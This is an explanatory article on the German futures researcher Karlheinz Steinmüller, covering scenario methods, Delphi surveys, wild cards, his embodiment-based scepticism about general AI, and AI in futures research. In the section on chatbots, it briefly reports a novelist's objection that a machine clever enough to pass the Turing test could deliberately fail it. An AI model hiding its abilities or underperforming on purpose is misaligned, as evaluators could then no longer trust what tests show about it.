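# Karlheinz Steinmüller on artificial intelligence and thinking machines

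## Who is Karlheinz Steinmüller, and why does he prefer scenarios to forecasts?

Karlheinz Steinmüller (born 1950) is a German physicist, philosopher, science fiction author and futures researcher. Futures research (*Zukunftsforschung*) is the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Its applied form, which consultants and institutes carry out for companies and governments, is called foresight. Steinmüller has written little directly on artificial intelligence. Of the 17 articles on futures research selected for his CV, two have AI in the title. He comes to the subject having spent more than three decades on the wider problem of how to say anything useful about a future nobody can observe.

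According to his CV, *Biographische Daten und Publikationen*, Steinmüller was born in Klingenthal, a small town in the Vogtland region of East Germany. He studied physics in Chemnitz and Berlin from 1969 to 1973 and took his diploma in theoretical solid-state physics. He then turned to philosophy, completing a doctorate at Berlin's Humboldt University in 1977 on the idea that living things are machines. For the next five years he worked at the ZKI, the East German Academy of Sciences' central institute for cybernetics and information processes, where he built mathematical models and computer simulations of ecological and economic systems, especially farmland, and worked on the theory of how populations grow and shrink.

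In 1982 he left to write full time with his wife, Angela Steinmüller. The couple published novels, stories, radio plays and essays, and came first in a 1989 poll of East Germany's most popular science fiction authors. After reunification he moved into futures research, joining the Secretariat for Futures Research in Gelsenkirchen in 1991 as a researcher and project leader. He co-founded the consultancy Z_punkt in 1997 and became its scientific director in 2001. Since 2010 he has also taught on the master's course in futures research at the Free University of Berlin. His public-sector projects include scenarios for the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline (2019) and, for the European Environment Agency, scenarios for a sustainable Europe (2021–2022).

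### The case against linear prediction

A forecast (*Prognose*) states that a particular thing will happen, often with a date or probability attached. The simplest way to make one is linear prediction, which extends a present trend on the assumption that it will continue unchanged. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, intended for comparison with others rather than as a forecast. Steinmüller wrote about these methods in a 1997 report, *Grundlagen und Methoden der Zukunftsforschung* (Foundations and Methods of Futures Research), which covers open futures, scenarios, expert surveys and technology foresight.

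The case for scenarios rests on a premise that most of Steinmüller's field shares. IZT's *Zukunftsforschung* (2022), a paper from a Berlin institute for futures studies, states that the future is in principle not fully determinable and that several futures are possible. If so, linear prediction is flawed from the start, because it means choosing one path and treating the rest as error.

A further premise, which Steinmüller states himself, is that trends break. He describes wild cards, surprising events that are unlikely but have very large effects, as able to torpedo a trend and create a new reality. Trends also bend without any surprise at all. Suppose that a pest population in a field doubles each season, from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800, and that the field can feed 1,000. Whoever extends the doubling expects 1,600 next season and 3,200 the season after. The data behind that prediction are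 perfectly good, but they contain no sign of the limit. (The example is only an illustration, though population dynamics was part of his work at the ZKI.)

The IZT paper also holds that there are many possible futures and that people can shape them. This makes predictions hard to score, because people may act on what they hear. A government that believes a warning about a shortage of nurses may train more nurses. If this prevents the shortage, the forecast will be wrong because it helped the government act in time.

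Planners still need some view of the future. Graf (2003), in *Was ist eigentlich Zukunftsforschung*, points out that every decision requires one, and that even a decision to do nothing rests on the prediction that everything will stay as it is. A planner who refuses to forecast has therefore made a linear prediction without noticing. If planners cannot avoid assumptions about the future, and no single set of assumptions is safe, they should work out several sets, or scenarios, and see how a decision fares under each.

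Steinmüller's position is orthodox in his field. Graf found that serious futures researchers agree, with "astonishing" unanimity, that the field does not aim to predict what awaits a person, an organisation or a country in the long run. He also observed that most of them had entered the field hoping, and often firmly believing, that prediction must be possible given the right theory, methods, data and enough money.

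The argument counts heavily against long-range predictions that give a single value and a date, but much less against forecasts that give probabilities. An insurer cannot determine which houses will burn down next year, but can forecast how many will well enough to run a business. Scenario-builders also rely on probability to some extent. The IZT paper includes "probable" futures in its definition of the field, and calling an event a wild card already means judging it unlikely. The disagreement with forecasters is therefore partly one of degree, about how far ahead and for what kinds of question a probability is still informative.

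### Asking experts

Instead of extending a curve, forecasters can ask experts. The best-known organised way to do this is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, typically about the year in which some technology will come into general use. Between rounds, the organisers send the experts the median and spread of the anonymous answers. They may also ask experts whose answers lie far from the rest for their reasons, and pass these on to the others. The spread usually narrows from one round to the next.

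The procedure's great advantage over a committee is that it keeps a loud or senior participant from dominating. But a narrow spread is evidence of agreement, not accuracy. An expert who moves towards the middle may have learned something from the others' reasons or may not want to be the odd one out, and the final figures don't show which. If all the experts share a blind spot, further rounds will not remove it. Steinmüller returned to the method in a 2023 article on the practical challenges that the "classic" Delphi poses for foresight.

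A team can use Delphi results to write scenarios. One scenario can draw on the dates that experts agree on, and another on the reasons the dissenters give.

### How to build a scenario

Steinmüller considers scenarios central to futures research and names three uses for them: analysis, mobilising the imagination, and capturing wild cards. A table of probabilities is poorly suited to mobilising the imagination, but a novelist can contribute to it. His volume *Envisioning Uncertain Futures* (2019) examines scenarios on public security, mobility and water use. Four of them are narratives from a project on security threats that emerging technologies might pose.

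Scenarios come in two broad types. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and describe where it could lead. Normative scenarios start from a future that somebody wants and describe what would have to happen to reach it. Building a scenario can be quite mechanical. A procedure common in German scenario work, and not unique to Steinmüller, goes roughly as follows.

1. The team fixes the question and the year, for example how people in Germany will work in 2030.
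2. It lists the factors that could influence the answer, such as migration, wages, automation and trade, and keeps those that matter most.
3. For each factor it writes down a few distinct ways in which things could turn out. Trade might grow, stagnate or collapse into blocs.
4. It checks which outcomes can coexist. A collapse of trade fits badly with an export boom, so any future that contains both drops out.
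5. It groups the combinations that survive, picks a handful that differ clearly from one another, and writes each up as a coherent picture or story.
6. It takes a decision that somebody actually faces and asks how it would turn out in each of these futures.

In the fourth step, the team sorts the possible combinations of outcomes by whether their parts fit together. Ten factors with three outcomes each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to judge one by one, so the team judges pairs of outcomes instead. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of outcomes, so 405 judgements are enough to sort the whole set.

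Those judgements are also the weak point. A great many consistent stories will never happen, and a vivid write-up can make an unlikely future feel likely. A factor that nobody lists in the second step appears in none of the futures. Steinmüller has raised a related worry about researchers' emotions. According to the description of *Gefühlte Zukunft* (Felt Future, 2022) in his CV, futures research strives for images of the future that are as objective as possible, yet emotions are present in every research process. The description also raises the questions of whether emotions influence the choice of subjects and methods and the presentation of results, and where foresight turns into "fearsight".

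### Eight scenarios for Germany

The clearest example of the method is *Deutschland neu denken* (Rethinking Germany), a book Steinmüller wrote with three other futures researchers (Burmeister, Fink and colleagues, 2018). It presents eight scenarios for Germany, developed over 18 months. The project came out of the D2030 initiative, which brought together citizens and experts from companies, research, campaign groups and foresight. According to the publisher's notice for the book, the project was the first to draw up alternative scenarios for Germany in 2030.

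*Rethinking Germany*, a notice on Steinmüller's website, lists the eight scenarios in four families. The three scenarios under "Acceleration" describe where Germany ends up if it faces up to change. Another three, under "New Horizons", concern freedom, justice and questions still open. "Deliberate Decoupling" is a single scenario about the opportunities and dangers of a separate German path. "Old Borders", also a single scenario, is subtitled "forward into the past".

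In the scenarios, digital technology is mainly a condition that Germany has to cope with. The futures in Steinmüller's summary range from decline in a globalised and digitalised world, through a Germany that seals itself off from outside influences, to new ways of living and working together. The publisher's notice warns that companies risk losing their chance to shape events in digital competition. The summary does not mention artificial intelligence. The futures differ in how the country responds to such pressures, which a linear prediction of, say, computing power would not show.

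Steinmüller and his co-authors are not neutral among their eight futures. A supporter of closed borders would be unlikely to choose the label "Forward into the past". Steinmüller's summary calls the book a fact-based plea for more visionary thinking and more courage for social experiments. Two of his co-authors, Klaus Burmeister and Beate Schulz-Montag, argued the same in *So geht Zukunft* (2018), an interview in Rundbrief. They said that the great challenge was to reinvent an industrial nation while it keeps running, and that the prosperity of the time left more room for experiments, which the country should use.

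This is acceptable by the field's own standards, since the IZT paper says that futures research always contains normative as well as analytical elements. But the plea also rests on a forecast. Steinmüller's summary rejects "carrying on as before", arguing that Germany would in the long run throw away its political and social room for manoeuvre. That may well be right, but the scenarios cannot establish it merely by showing that other futures are conceivable.

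### Can a set of scenarios be wrong?

The main objection to this approach is that a set of scenarios can hardly be proved wrong. A forecast that an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2030 can be scored. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast would score 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and over a hundred such forecasts the difference between a good forecaster and a bad one becomes clear. Eight scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored. If Germany in 2030 has accelerated in some respects and closed itself off in others, all eight will look partly right.

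By definition, a scenario describes a possible future without predicting it, so it isn't wrong if that future doesn't happen. A client still needs a way to tell careful scenarios from careless ones, and there are two tests. The first is to check the facts and causal claims in each scenario, which can be refuted like any others. The second is to check whether the whole set left out what actually happened. If Germany in 2030 resembles none of the eight scenarios, nor any mixture of them, the team will have missed something that mattered. This second test is weak, because eight varied scenarios cover many possibilities, and the more scenarios a team writes, the less likely the set is to fail.

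In his summary of the book, Steinmüller does not address the objection. He defends the scenarios by their purpose, which is to get people to think further ahead and to try things out. By that standard, a scenario could succeed by provoking a decision that keeps it from coming true. That would be very hard to show, since nobody can observe what would have happened in Germany without the book. Steinmüller has also worked on quality in futures research, co-editing a 2015 handbook of standards and criteria that appeared in English in 2022. His CV lists a 2026 essay, "Explorationen, sich verzweigende Wege und ein ernüchternder Rückblick" (Explorations, Branching Paths and a Sobering Look Back), but gives only the title, which is not enough to conclude that he has changed his mind.

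## How does he treat surprises, including AI breakthroughs and failures?

Scenarios are of little help if something happens that none of them allowed for. Steinmüller's remedy is to think up such events in advance. In 2004 he and Angela Steinmüller published *Wild Cards*, which combines a short theory of surprising events with a catalogue of examples. His CV also lists wild-card projects for the German armed forces (2019) and for the OECD and the European Environment Agency (2020).

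### What counts as a wild card

Three research institutes, in France, Denmark and the United States, brought the term "wild card" into futures research in 1992 to mean a future event or development that is relatively improbable but likely to have a high impact on business. The Steinmüllers build on this definition in the book's introduction, *Prognosen von gestern, Überraschungen von heute* (2004) (Yesterday's Forecasts, Today's Surprises), and give wild cards five features. A wild card, which can be one event or a chain of them, breaks trends, is unlikely, has far-reaching effects, comes as a surprise and changes the terms in which people think about the world. Because of this last feature, the couple call wild cards "future quakes".

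This last feature distinguishes a wild card from an ordinary risk. The Steinmüllers think that the criteria of risk analysis, low probability and serious consequences, miss what is essential. The reactor accident near Harrisburg in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 were both nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl permanently changed public thinking about nuclear power. It is also impossible to estimate a wild card's probability from past records. Seismologists can estimate the risk of an earthquake in southern Germany because they have long records and the underlying tectonics stay the same, whereas a wild card is more like a change in the tectonics.

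A wild card also differs from a trend, which continues an existing development. On their page about the book *Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt*, the couple write that trends "close" the future while wild cards open up new ones. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight*, describe a weak signal as a slight change that may hint at a coming wild card if somebody reads it correctly. That is hard to do, and they give the example of Nancy Kress's novels about people who never sleep, which could be a satire on shorter nights, a guess about human evolution or a complaint about mental overload.

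The same chapter distinguishes wild cards, which somebody has usually thought of beforehand, from what the writer Nassim Taleb calls black swans, which nobody had considered until they occurred. The Steinmüllers note that before September 11, 2001, a few American futures researchers and science fiction writers had imagined terrorism on that scale.

The word "unlikely" makes the definition awkward. The Steinmüllers ask whether a German government would ever privatise the motorways, and whether the right odds against it over twenty years are ten to one or a hundred to one. They concede that mathematics generally fails here, and that analogies and arguments for and against help only a little. Once the event has happened, people quietly raise their earlier estimate, reasoning that the state was so short of money that privatisation was bound to come.

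### From a list of surprises to a tested plan

Hauptman and Steinmüller describe iKNOW, an EU project that ran from 2008 to 2011 and collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals. The team drew on experts and also searched science fiction, which yielded items of about the same quality as other sources did. It then picked 60 wild cards and 60 weak signals for closer study.

Next comes rating. The iKNOW experts scored each wild card from 1 to 5 for the priority that policymakers should give it, both within ten years and later. They used the same scale for its impact on eight areas, including the economy, security and ecosystems, and they judged how well prepared decision makers were. Preparedness was generally very low, even for wild cards that the experts considered very important. Another scheme, Petersen's Arlington Impact Index, has seven factors:

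- how soon the event might come;
- how far its effects would reach;
- how vulnerable the people or systems affected are;
- how certain the outcome is, with more uncertainty counting as more impact;
- how much opposition the outcome would meet;
- how fast the change would proceed;
- how deeply it would touch people's lives.

The index ranks surprises by how much they would matter, and probability is not among its seven factors. This is sensible if nobody can estimate the odds, but every score is still a judgement.

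The team then describes the event by asking "What if?" and tracing its effects. The Steinmüllers do this for a breakthrough that makes fuel cells light and cheap. Hydrogen cars and energy storage in buildings would transform the transport and energy industries, and the companies that moved first would push others out of the market. Since people could store solar power cheaply, oil might lose importance, and a technical advance in one or two industries would then affect world politics. The couple warn that each further link in this chain of effects brings in more factors and more feedback. The most dramatic effects are therefore also the least certain. If three links each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would have only a 34 per cent chance.

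Last, the team plays the card against a scenario. In a hypothetical scenario, a city might rely on a new gas-fired power station until 2050. The team could let the fuel-cell breakthrough happen in 2035 and ask whether the station would still pay for itself. If not, the city could build a smaller one or build in stages. A plan that still works after several such cards is more robust than one that works only if nothing unusual happens.

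Steinmüller sees this last use as secondary. *preparing for the unpredictable*, a note on an essay he wrote for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, sets out his three propositions. He argues that planners should focus much more on wild cards than on trends. He considers it important to add wild cards to scenario studies, but more important to explore them independently. He also holds that policymakers will take wild cards seriously only after a chance to "play" with them.

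### Computers, robots and AI in the catalogue

According to the CV, the book contains 57 wild cards. *Content Wild-Cards* lists the titles in six groups, from innovation to the environment. Five titles clearly relate to computers, networks or robots: "Your friend, the robot", "End of Moore's law", "There's nothing more secret on the net", "Learning by Download" and "Cyber-Zorro strikes". None mentions artificial intelligence.

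The list does not include the causes and effects that the couple assumed, and they can't be inferred from the titles. "Your friend, the robot" could refer to machines that comfort lonely people or to machines that spy on them. Because no entry on AI can be confirmed, the worked example above uses the fuel-cell case from the introduction.

Hauptman and Steinmüller give the details of a card in the iKNOW collection on a theme similar to "Learning by Download". In this scenario, a neural implant lets people learn without conscious effort. Wealthy schools wire up their pupils, who learn more, but society becomes more divided and people begin to fear brainwashing. The technology acts on human brains, and the description does not involve a thinking machine. The chapter mentions machines more intelligent than people only in a list of questions that science fiction writers ask.

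The introduction to *Wild Cards* discusses one computer failure, the "Y2K bug". Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so people feared that on January 1, 2000 computers would jump back to 1900, causing power grids and military systems to fail. Companies and authorities checked their machines, while a minority of people bought generators and army rations. The crash did not come, and the Steinmüllers partly credit the precautions. They may be right, but the day would also have passed quietly if the danger had been small all along. Anyone who prepares for an AI failure will have the same difficulty showing afterwards that the money was well spent.

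### FESTOS and the self-destructing goods

FESTOS, the EU security project behind the four narratives in *Envisioning Uncertain Futures*, applied the method to technology that does not yet exist. The team began with horizon scanning, a systematic search of publications and data for early signs of change, to find embryonic technologies. It concentrated on surprising malicious uses of technologies being developed for good purposes. Experts estimated when each technology might arrive, how easily terrorists or criminals could abuse it, and how likely and severe the threat would be. Unlikely but severe threats were possible wild cards.

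At a workshop, specialists then combined technologies. Everyday objects built by molecular manufacturing and connected to the internet might one day repair themselves and receive upgrades remotely, but a virus or a hostile signal might turn self-repair into self-destruction. This possibility became the wild card behind "At the flea market", the only one of the four FESTOS scenarios that Hauptman and Steinmüller trace from first idea to story. A participant had mentioned in passing that such goods might turn up on the black market. The team later changed this to a flea market selling old things from before the nanotechnology era, which the virus could not harm. Steinmüller wrote the story.

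The chapter has limited bearing on AI because it calls the objects "intelligent" but gives them no aims of their own, and the danger comes from people abusing them. But its mechanism, a remote channel that lets a maker improve millions of devices and an attacker ruin them, does carry over to AI. Hauptman and Steinmüller also warn that the writer of a narrative scenario can slip in value judgements through adjectives, and they thought it necessary to avoid "denigrating" nanotechnology. They recommend that a small group review such stories, though in their experience too much feedback can destroy a scenario.

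### AI among the dangers to humanity

AI appears explicitly in a 2021 article by Steinmüller and the risk researcher Lars Gerhold. According to *Existential Threats*, a note on Steinmüller's website, they analysed twenty threats to humankind as a whole, and eight experts assessed how uncertain each was and what could be done to prevent the final catastrophe. Its examples include asteroid impacts, nuclear war and "risks from alien or artificial intelligence".

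That shows AI is one of the dangers, but not where it ranks, because the note includes no scores. Even a ranking would need careful handling, because if one of the eight experts changed their mind, an average on a five-point scale could shift by as much as half a point, which could easily reorder a list of twenty. The note also doesn't distinguish Steinmüller's own view of AI from Gerhold's or the experts'.

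His talks add few specifics. *ein wirklich weiter blick in die zukunft*, a note on a lecture he gave in Berlin in 2016, mentions existential dangers and what the absence of alien super-civilisations might imply for humanity's future, but not AI. *Wild Cards in Podcasts* covers two German programmes, from December 2025 and April 2026. In the second, he mainly argued that companies and authorities need extreme scenarios to build effective strategies. Neither note includes a statement on AI risk or regulation, though he may well have discussed both on air.

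Steinmüller's CV also lists a 2025 contribution to the Finnish government's report on the future, "Scenarios can be enriched with wild cards". The report, Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), has a chapter with almost the same title in Finnish. The government suggests using wild cards as disruptive events that support or modify its four scenarios for 2045. One of the four is a world of technology giants, and "technological disruption" is among the fourteen uncertainties the ministries used to build the scenarios. Technological upheaval is thus part of the main scenarios, but these don't show what Steinmüller thinks because the ministries produced them.

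A news summary by illuminem gives three examples of the report's wild cards: an African economic boom, a collapse of the Gulf Stream and a breakthrough in human longevity. None concerns AI, but the full report may include one that does. Two of the examples resemble titles in the 2004 catalogue, "Displacement of the Gulf Stream" and "Life expectancy 100", so some wild cards seem to stay on the list for twenty years.

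### Is an AI breakthrough still a wild card?

A catalogue of surprises covers only what its compilers can imagine. Hauptman and Steinmüller accept this limit. Nobody can analyse a true unknown, so they work instead with invented examples that convey what a surprising future might be like. Science fiction gives them more possibilities to consider, but only ones that someone has imagined.

An entry that comes true doesn't prove much either. Suppose each of the 57 wild cards had a 5 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would happen is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95 per cent, and on average about three would. A long enough list will contain some hits by luck, and "World financial crash" and "The new plague", both in the 2004 list, may be among them. The same arithmetic supports Steinmüller's case for taking wild cards seriously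 as a group, since some will probably happen even if each is unlikely.

What counts as unlikely also changes over time. The Steinmüllers insist that a probable event cannot be a wild card. Their example is the traffic jam at the start of the school holidays. Drivers don't know exactly where it will be, but they plan for it, so it belongs to the "standard future", and a clear road would be the surprise. In 2026, many researchers expect further breakthroughs in AI, so by the couple's rule a breakthrough as such is no longer a wild card, however large its effects. A sudden and lasting halt in AI progress would now fit the definition better.

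An AI breakthrough could still be a wild card for a pension fund or a town council that has never considered one. The 2018 chapter defines low likelihood as likelihood "as currently perceived by most people", and the 2004 introduction allows that the same event may surprise experts but not the public, or the reverse. The drawback is that a catalogue of wild cards would need to state whom each event would surprise, and when.

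Hauptman and Steinmüller admit that nobody has the resources to prepare for every wild card, so an event given that label has to compete for planners' attention with ideas such as invisibility sprays. An AI breakthrough that many specialists expect should therefore be in the main scenarios, and wild cards should be kept for less expected developments, such as the abrupt failure of systems that hospitals or banks depend on.

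## Does he think that machines can think?

Steinmüller has not published a plain yes or no. He comes closest in a short, undated note on his website, where he calls it "at best open" whether AI can overcome its limits. He also describes general AI, which could handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, as hyped. He is sceptical but does not rule out a thinking machine. His doctoral thesis, written decades earlier, addressed the related question of whether living things are machines.

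### Living machines and thinking machines

Steinmüller's 1977 thesis was titled "Die Maschinentheorie des Lebens" (The Machine Theory of Life) and subtitled "Philosophical Problems of Biological Mechanism". Mechanism is the view that an organism is a machine whose physical parts and their interactions account for everything it does. The traditional opposing view, vitalism, holds that living things contain some force or principle that dead matter lacks. The dispute was old by 1977, and Schultz had used the same main title in 1909, though that alone doesn't show that Steinmüller was replying to him.

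Whether an organism is a machine and whether a machine can think are separate questions, and philosophers have answered them in different combinations. René Descartes held that animals are automata and that the human body works like one, but he attributed thought only to an immaterial soul. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked on a calculating machine for about four decades, partly to show that a machine could perform a mental activity considered unique to humans. But he also argued that someone walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception.

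The two questions are related, because if mechanism is true of people, including their brains, then at least one kind of machine already thinks. But this doesn't show that a digital computer can think, since a brain may do something that a computer does not. Somebody could also reject mechanism about life and still accept that computers can think, because they see thinking as a kind of calculation that needs no living body. So even a clear verdict on mechanism would not settle what Steinmüller thinks about AI.

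His CV does not state the thesis's conclusion. The word "problems" in the subtitle suggests criticism, but it is weak evidence. East Germany's official philosophy, dialectical materialism, rejected both vitalism and the reduction of life to mechanics, so a doctoral candidate in Berlin had reason to find fault with mechanism whatever he privately believed.

His next job, at the Academy's cybernetics institute, doesn't settle the question either. Cybernetics uses the same concepts to describe control in animals and machines. A thermostat and a human body both compare a temperature with a target and correct the difference. An engineer can use the same equations for both without believing they are the same kind of thing.

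### Promises and myths

The first article in his CV with AI in its title is "Künstliche Intelligenz – Verheissungen und Mythen" (Artificial Intelligence – Promises and Myths), from 2018. The CV does not show which claims about AI he counted as promises and which as myths. The vocabulary was common in German debate at the time. One example is *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a 2021 essay by Kreowski and Krieger that first appeared in a volume called "The Great Promise". In its subtitle, they accept the "artificial" but doubt the "intelligence". They trace the field back to a few young American scientists in 1956 and describe the hopes for general AI as unfulfilled.

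There is better evidence of what Steinmüller means by a myth about technology in general. He and Angela Steinmüller discussed several such myths in the introduction to their 2006 book on future technologies, Z_punkt's *Der Blick ins 21. Jahrhundert* (A Look into the 21st Century). One is the belief that whatever is possible will be built. The couple object that an invention must also pay for itself, find a market and fit into a culture. Their example is the flying car. They think manufacturers could have mass-produced it long ago for about the price of a very expensive limousine, but air safety stands in the way.

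The couple add that a good share of past technological dreams have failed, but that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which ones will. Anyone who accepts this has reason to doubt confident forecasts about general AI, whether they are that it will come or that it never will.

The Steinmüllers also reject as a myth the idea that technological progress destroys jobs on balance, which is the closest he comes to a statement on machines and jobs. They estimate that Germany has probably lost at least 100 million jobs since about 1800, in farming, textiles, mining and elsewhere, and has gained roughly as many. They blame the unemployment of their day mainly on Germany's attachment to the working patterns of the industrial age. To explain why machines had not made labour superfluous, they quote the Social Democrat Eduard Bernstein, who observed in 1909 that each task needed less work than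 before but people demanded vastly more output.

Bernstein's explanation holds as long as people can do some of the additional work better or more cheaply than machines can. General AI might change that, because a machine able to do the old office jobs could do many of the new ones too. The couple do not discuss this possibility. Their figures cover 200 years in which every machine left most intellectual work to people, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a machine that took over most of that work.

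### The argument from the body

Steinmüller makes his own argument about AI in one sentence of his web note, *The Electronic Pythia*. He wrote the note in 2022 or later, since he refers to a "recent" journal discussion that included his *Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?* (2022). The note is mainly about using AI in futures research, and he sketches three scenarios for this. Only the most ambitious, an AI oracle, presupposes general AI, and there he gives his reason for doubt: "without being embodied and situated it has no access to common sense".

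Being embodied means having a body that senses and acts. Being situated means being somewhere in particular, among things and people that matter to what one is doing. Common sense is the stock of ordinary knowledge that people rarely bother to state, for instance that a string can pull a box but can't push it, or that a guest who keeps glancing at the clock may want to leave. Spelled out, with one step that Steinmüller leaves unstated, the argument runs as follows:

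1. Common sense requires a body and a place in the world.
2. AI has neither.
3. General AI would need common sense (the unstated step).
4. So it is at best open whether AI can overcome its limits, and the talk of general AI is hype.

The idea that intelligence needs a body is much older than the note. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the early critics whom Kreowski and Krieger discuss, argued in the 1970s that people handle everyday situations through bodily skill and a background of shared practices, which programmers cannot write down as a list of facts. By the turn of the century, some AI researchers had adopted a similar idea as a basis for building robots. The journalist auf dem Hövel (2002) visits a Swiss centre of this "new paradigm" in his tour of the field, *Abenteuer Künstliche Intelligenz*, in a chapter on the thesis that every mind needs a body.

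**Does common sense need a body?** The obvious objection to the first premise is that people leave traces of their common sense in what they write and film. Somebody blind from birth can learn from conversation that ripe bananas are usually yellow, and a model trained on billions of sentences might pick up a great deal of everyday knowledge in the same way. Öffentliche IT's *(Un)ergründlich* (2020) reports the hope that deep learning, in which a many-layered network extracts patterns from large amounts of data, would let people train machines on common-sense knowledge. Steinmüller could reply that the model can connect words only to other words, without the body and four other senses that the blind person has.

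Experiments with video address this more directly. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary film clips. They then adapted a test that psychologists use on babies, showing the network possible events and impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring how far each departed from its predictions. The errors were larger for the impossible events, so the network had learned regularities such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Even a version trained on one week of video did better than chance.

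This network had no body and had never pushed or dropped anything, so the result counts against the strict form of the first premise, that a system without a body has no access to common sense at all. It does not show that such a system can gain much common sense. In *IntPhys 2*, also from 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues used the same kind of test with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tried scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while people were almost always right. Those scores are for the models of mid-2025 and are weak evidence of what later ones can do.

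Both experiments test whether a system can tell possible from impossible motion. Neither covers the guest glancing at the clock or requires a system to do anything with what it has learned. Neither team compared a model with a body to one without, which is the comparison needed to test Steinmüller's premise. If a robot learned the same regularities from far less data, he would have a good case that bodies help, but not that they are indispensable.

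The novelists Judith and Christian Vogt give a more ordinary example in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, a German science fiction yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2024). They point out that nobody can simply tell an image generator that a hand normally has five fingers, because the program has no concept of a hand or of what hands are for. It needs many more pictures of hands instead. The Vogts take this as evidence that the program does not understand, which fits Steinmüller's premise well. But they also allow that the program may eventually draw hands correctly. If more pictures can correct the mistake, it does not prove a permanent limit, and critics would need some other sign that understanding is missing.

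**Does AI lack a body?** The second premise is true of a program that only answers typed questions, but not of every AI system. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in 2025, controls robot arms using camera images and spoken instructions. Still, the Vogts wrote in 2024 that robotics had not kept up with machine learning, and a robot arm is very different from a body that gets hungry or can be hurt. Steinmüller doesn't specify whether common sense requires a body of that kind, which robots will not have soon, or only cameras, arms and the ability to learn from mistakes, which engineers are already working on.

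"Situated" can be interpreted just as broadly. A software agent that edits files, runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is acting in an environment that responds to it. But that environment is digital, and the agent has nothing at stake there comparable to a person's risk of breaking a leg. The deepest disagreement here is probably over whether common sense depends on having something at stake, which the video experiments do not test.

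This premise also limits the argument's scope. Steinmüller says that AI has no access to common sense *without* being embodied and situated, so his argument covers only machines that are not. It would not apply to a robot that grew up among people, if anybody could build one. The claim that no machine could ever think would need a different argument.

**Does general AI need common sense?** General AI is defined as covering the whole range of intellectual tasks, and many of these require unstated everyday knowledge. For example, a lawyer advising two sisters about an inheritance has to notice what neither of them will say. A system could be excellent at algebra or at translating contracts without knowing how to carry a bowl of soup, and an objector might say that enough such abilities would amount to general AI for most practical purposes. The unstated assumption that general AI needs common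 sense looks sound for general AI in the full sense, but much weaker for AI that is merely very capable and widely used.

Steinmüller is more cautious than his premises require. If AI had no access to common sense and could never acquire a body, general AI would be impossible, yet he says only that the matter is "at best open". He also ends the parenthesis with three dots, so he evidently has further restrictions in mind. "Hyped" is a separate judgement, meaning that the excitement runs ahead of the evidence, which can be true of a technology that later arrives. The railways had their speculative bubbles, as the Steinmüllers note in their 2006 introduction, and still transformed the nineteenth century.

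### Chatbots and stories

In 2024 Steinmüller contributed an essay of about eight pages, "Meine Erfahrungen mit künstlicher Intelligenz" (My Experiences with Artificial Intelligence), to the same yearbook as the Vogts. AI was the issue's main theme. Wylutzki and Kettlitz write in their editorial that the contributors express fears and doubts but also offer hopeful outlooks and reports from their own workshops. They don't say which of these descriptions fits Steinmüller, and the title doesn't indicate which programs he used or what he thought of them. His CV lists no interview or lecture on chatbots, machine creativity or machine consciousness.

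Other contributors to the yearbook do discuss whether machines can think. The writer Dietmar Dath refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine may be credited with thought if people conversing with it, without seeing it, cannot tell whether it is a machine. Dath mentions the novelist Ian McDonald's objection that a machine clever enough to pass the test may also be clever enough to fail it on purpose. The Vogts raise the opposite worry, that people see minds where there are none. They cite a 1944 animated film of geometric shapes, in which viewers saw chases, fights and love stories.

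Steinmüller's argument from the body concerns how a system comes by its knowledge, not how it performs in a conversation test, so a chatbot's fluency alone would not refute it. But the argument provides no test of its own. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine has common sense must still look at what it does, and a critic whom no performance would satisfy has made the claim untestable.

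The Steinmüllers' fiction often features machines, but it is not a reliable guide to his views, because a character's opinion is not the author's and the joint works are as much Angela Steinmüller's as his. The one clear link he draws himself between the fiction and his views is in the latest edition of their story collection, Steinmüller and Steinmüller's *Computerdämmerung* (2023), whose title the couple translate as "Twilight of the Digital Age". One question behind the stories is what would happen if toy robots became part of family life. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the stories first appeared between 1979 and 2010, so the earliest date from his years at the cybernetics institute.

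Karlheinz Steinmüller alone wrote the new preface, "Of punched cards and the end of the computer age", which connects the stories with real stages in the development of information technology. That makes the collection partly a record of how computers looked to two writers over three decades, from punched-card machines to the internet. The "end of the computer age" could mean that computers have become too ordinary to name an age after, and it shouldn't be read as a forecast that AI will fail. The couple made a similar point in 2006, when they wrote that technology becomes invisible once people have made it part of their routines.

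## Can AI do a futures researcher's work?

Steinmüller has dealt with AI most directly where it affects his own profession. In March 2021 he gave a talk at a joint meeting of the Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung (an association of futures researchers), the Berlin master's course he teaches on, and the course's alumni. He developed the talk into a 2022 essay for the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung*, "Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?" (Can Artificial Intelligence Do Futures Research?), which he calls a "speculative" contribution in the subtitle. The journal printed the essay with replies from readers. Many took part, according to the abstract, but the abstract does not name them, give their objections or summarise Steinmüller's argument.

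At a Berlin symposium in June 2022, the organisers of *Kann ZukunftsForschung KI?* (2022) reversed the question, asking what futures research could contribute to the debate about AI. They offered workshops on trend signals, images of the future and speculative fiction.

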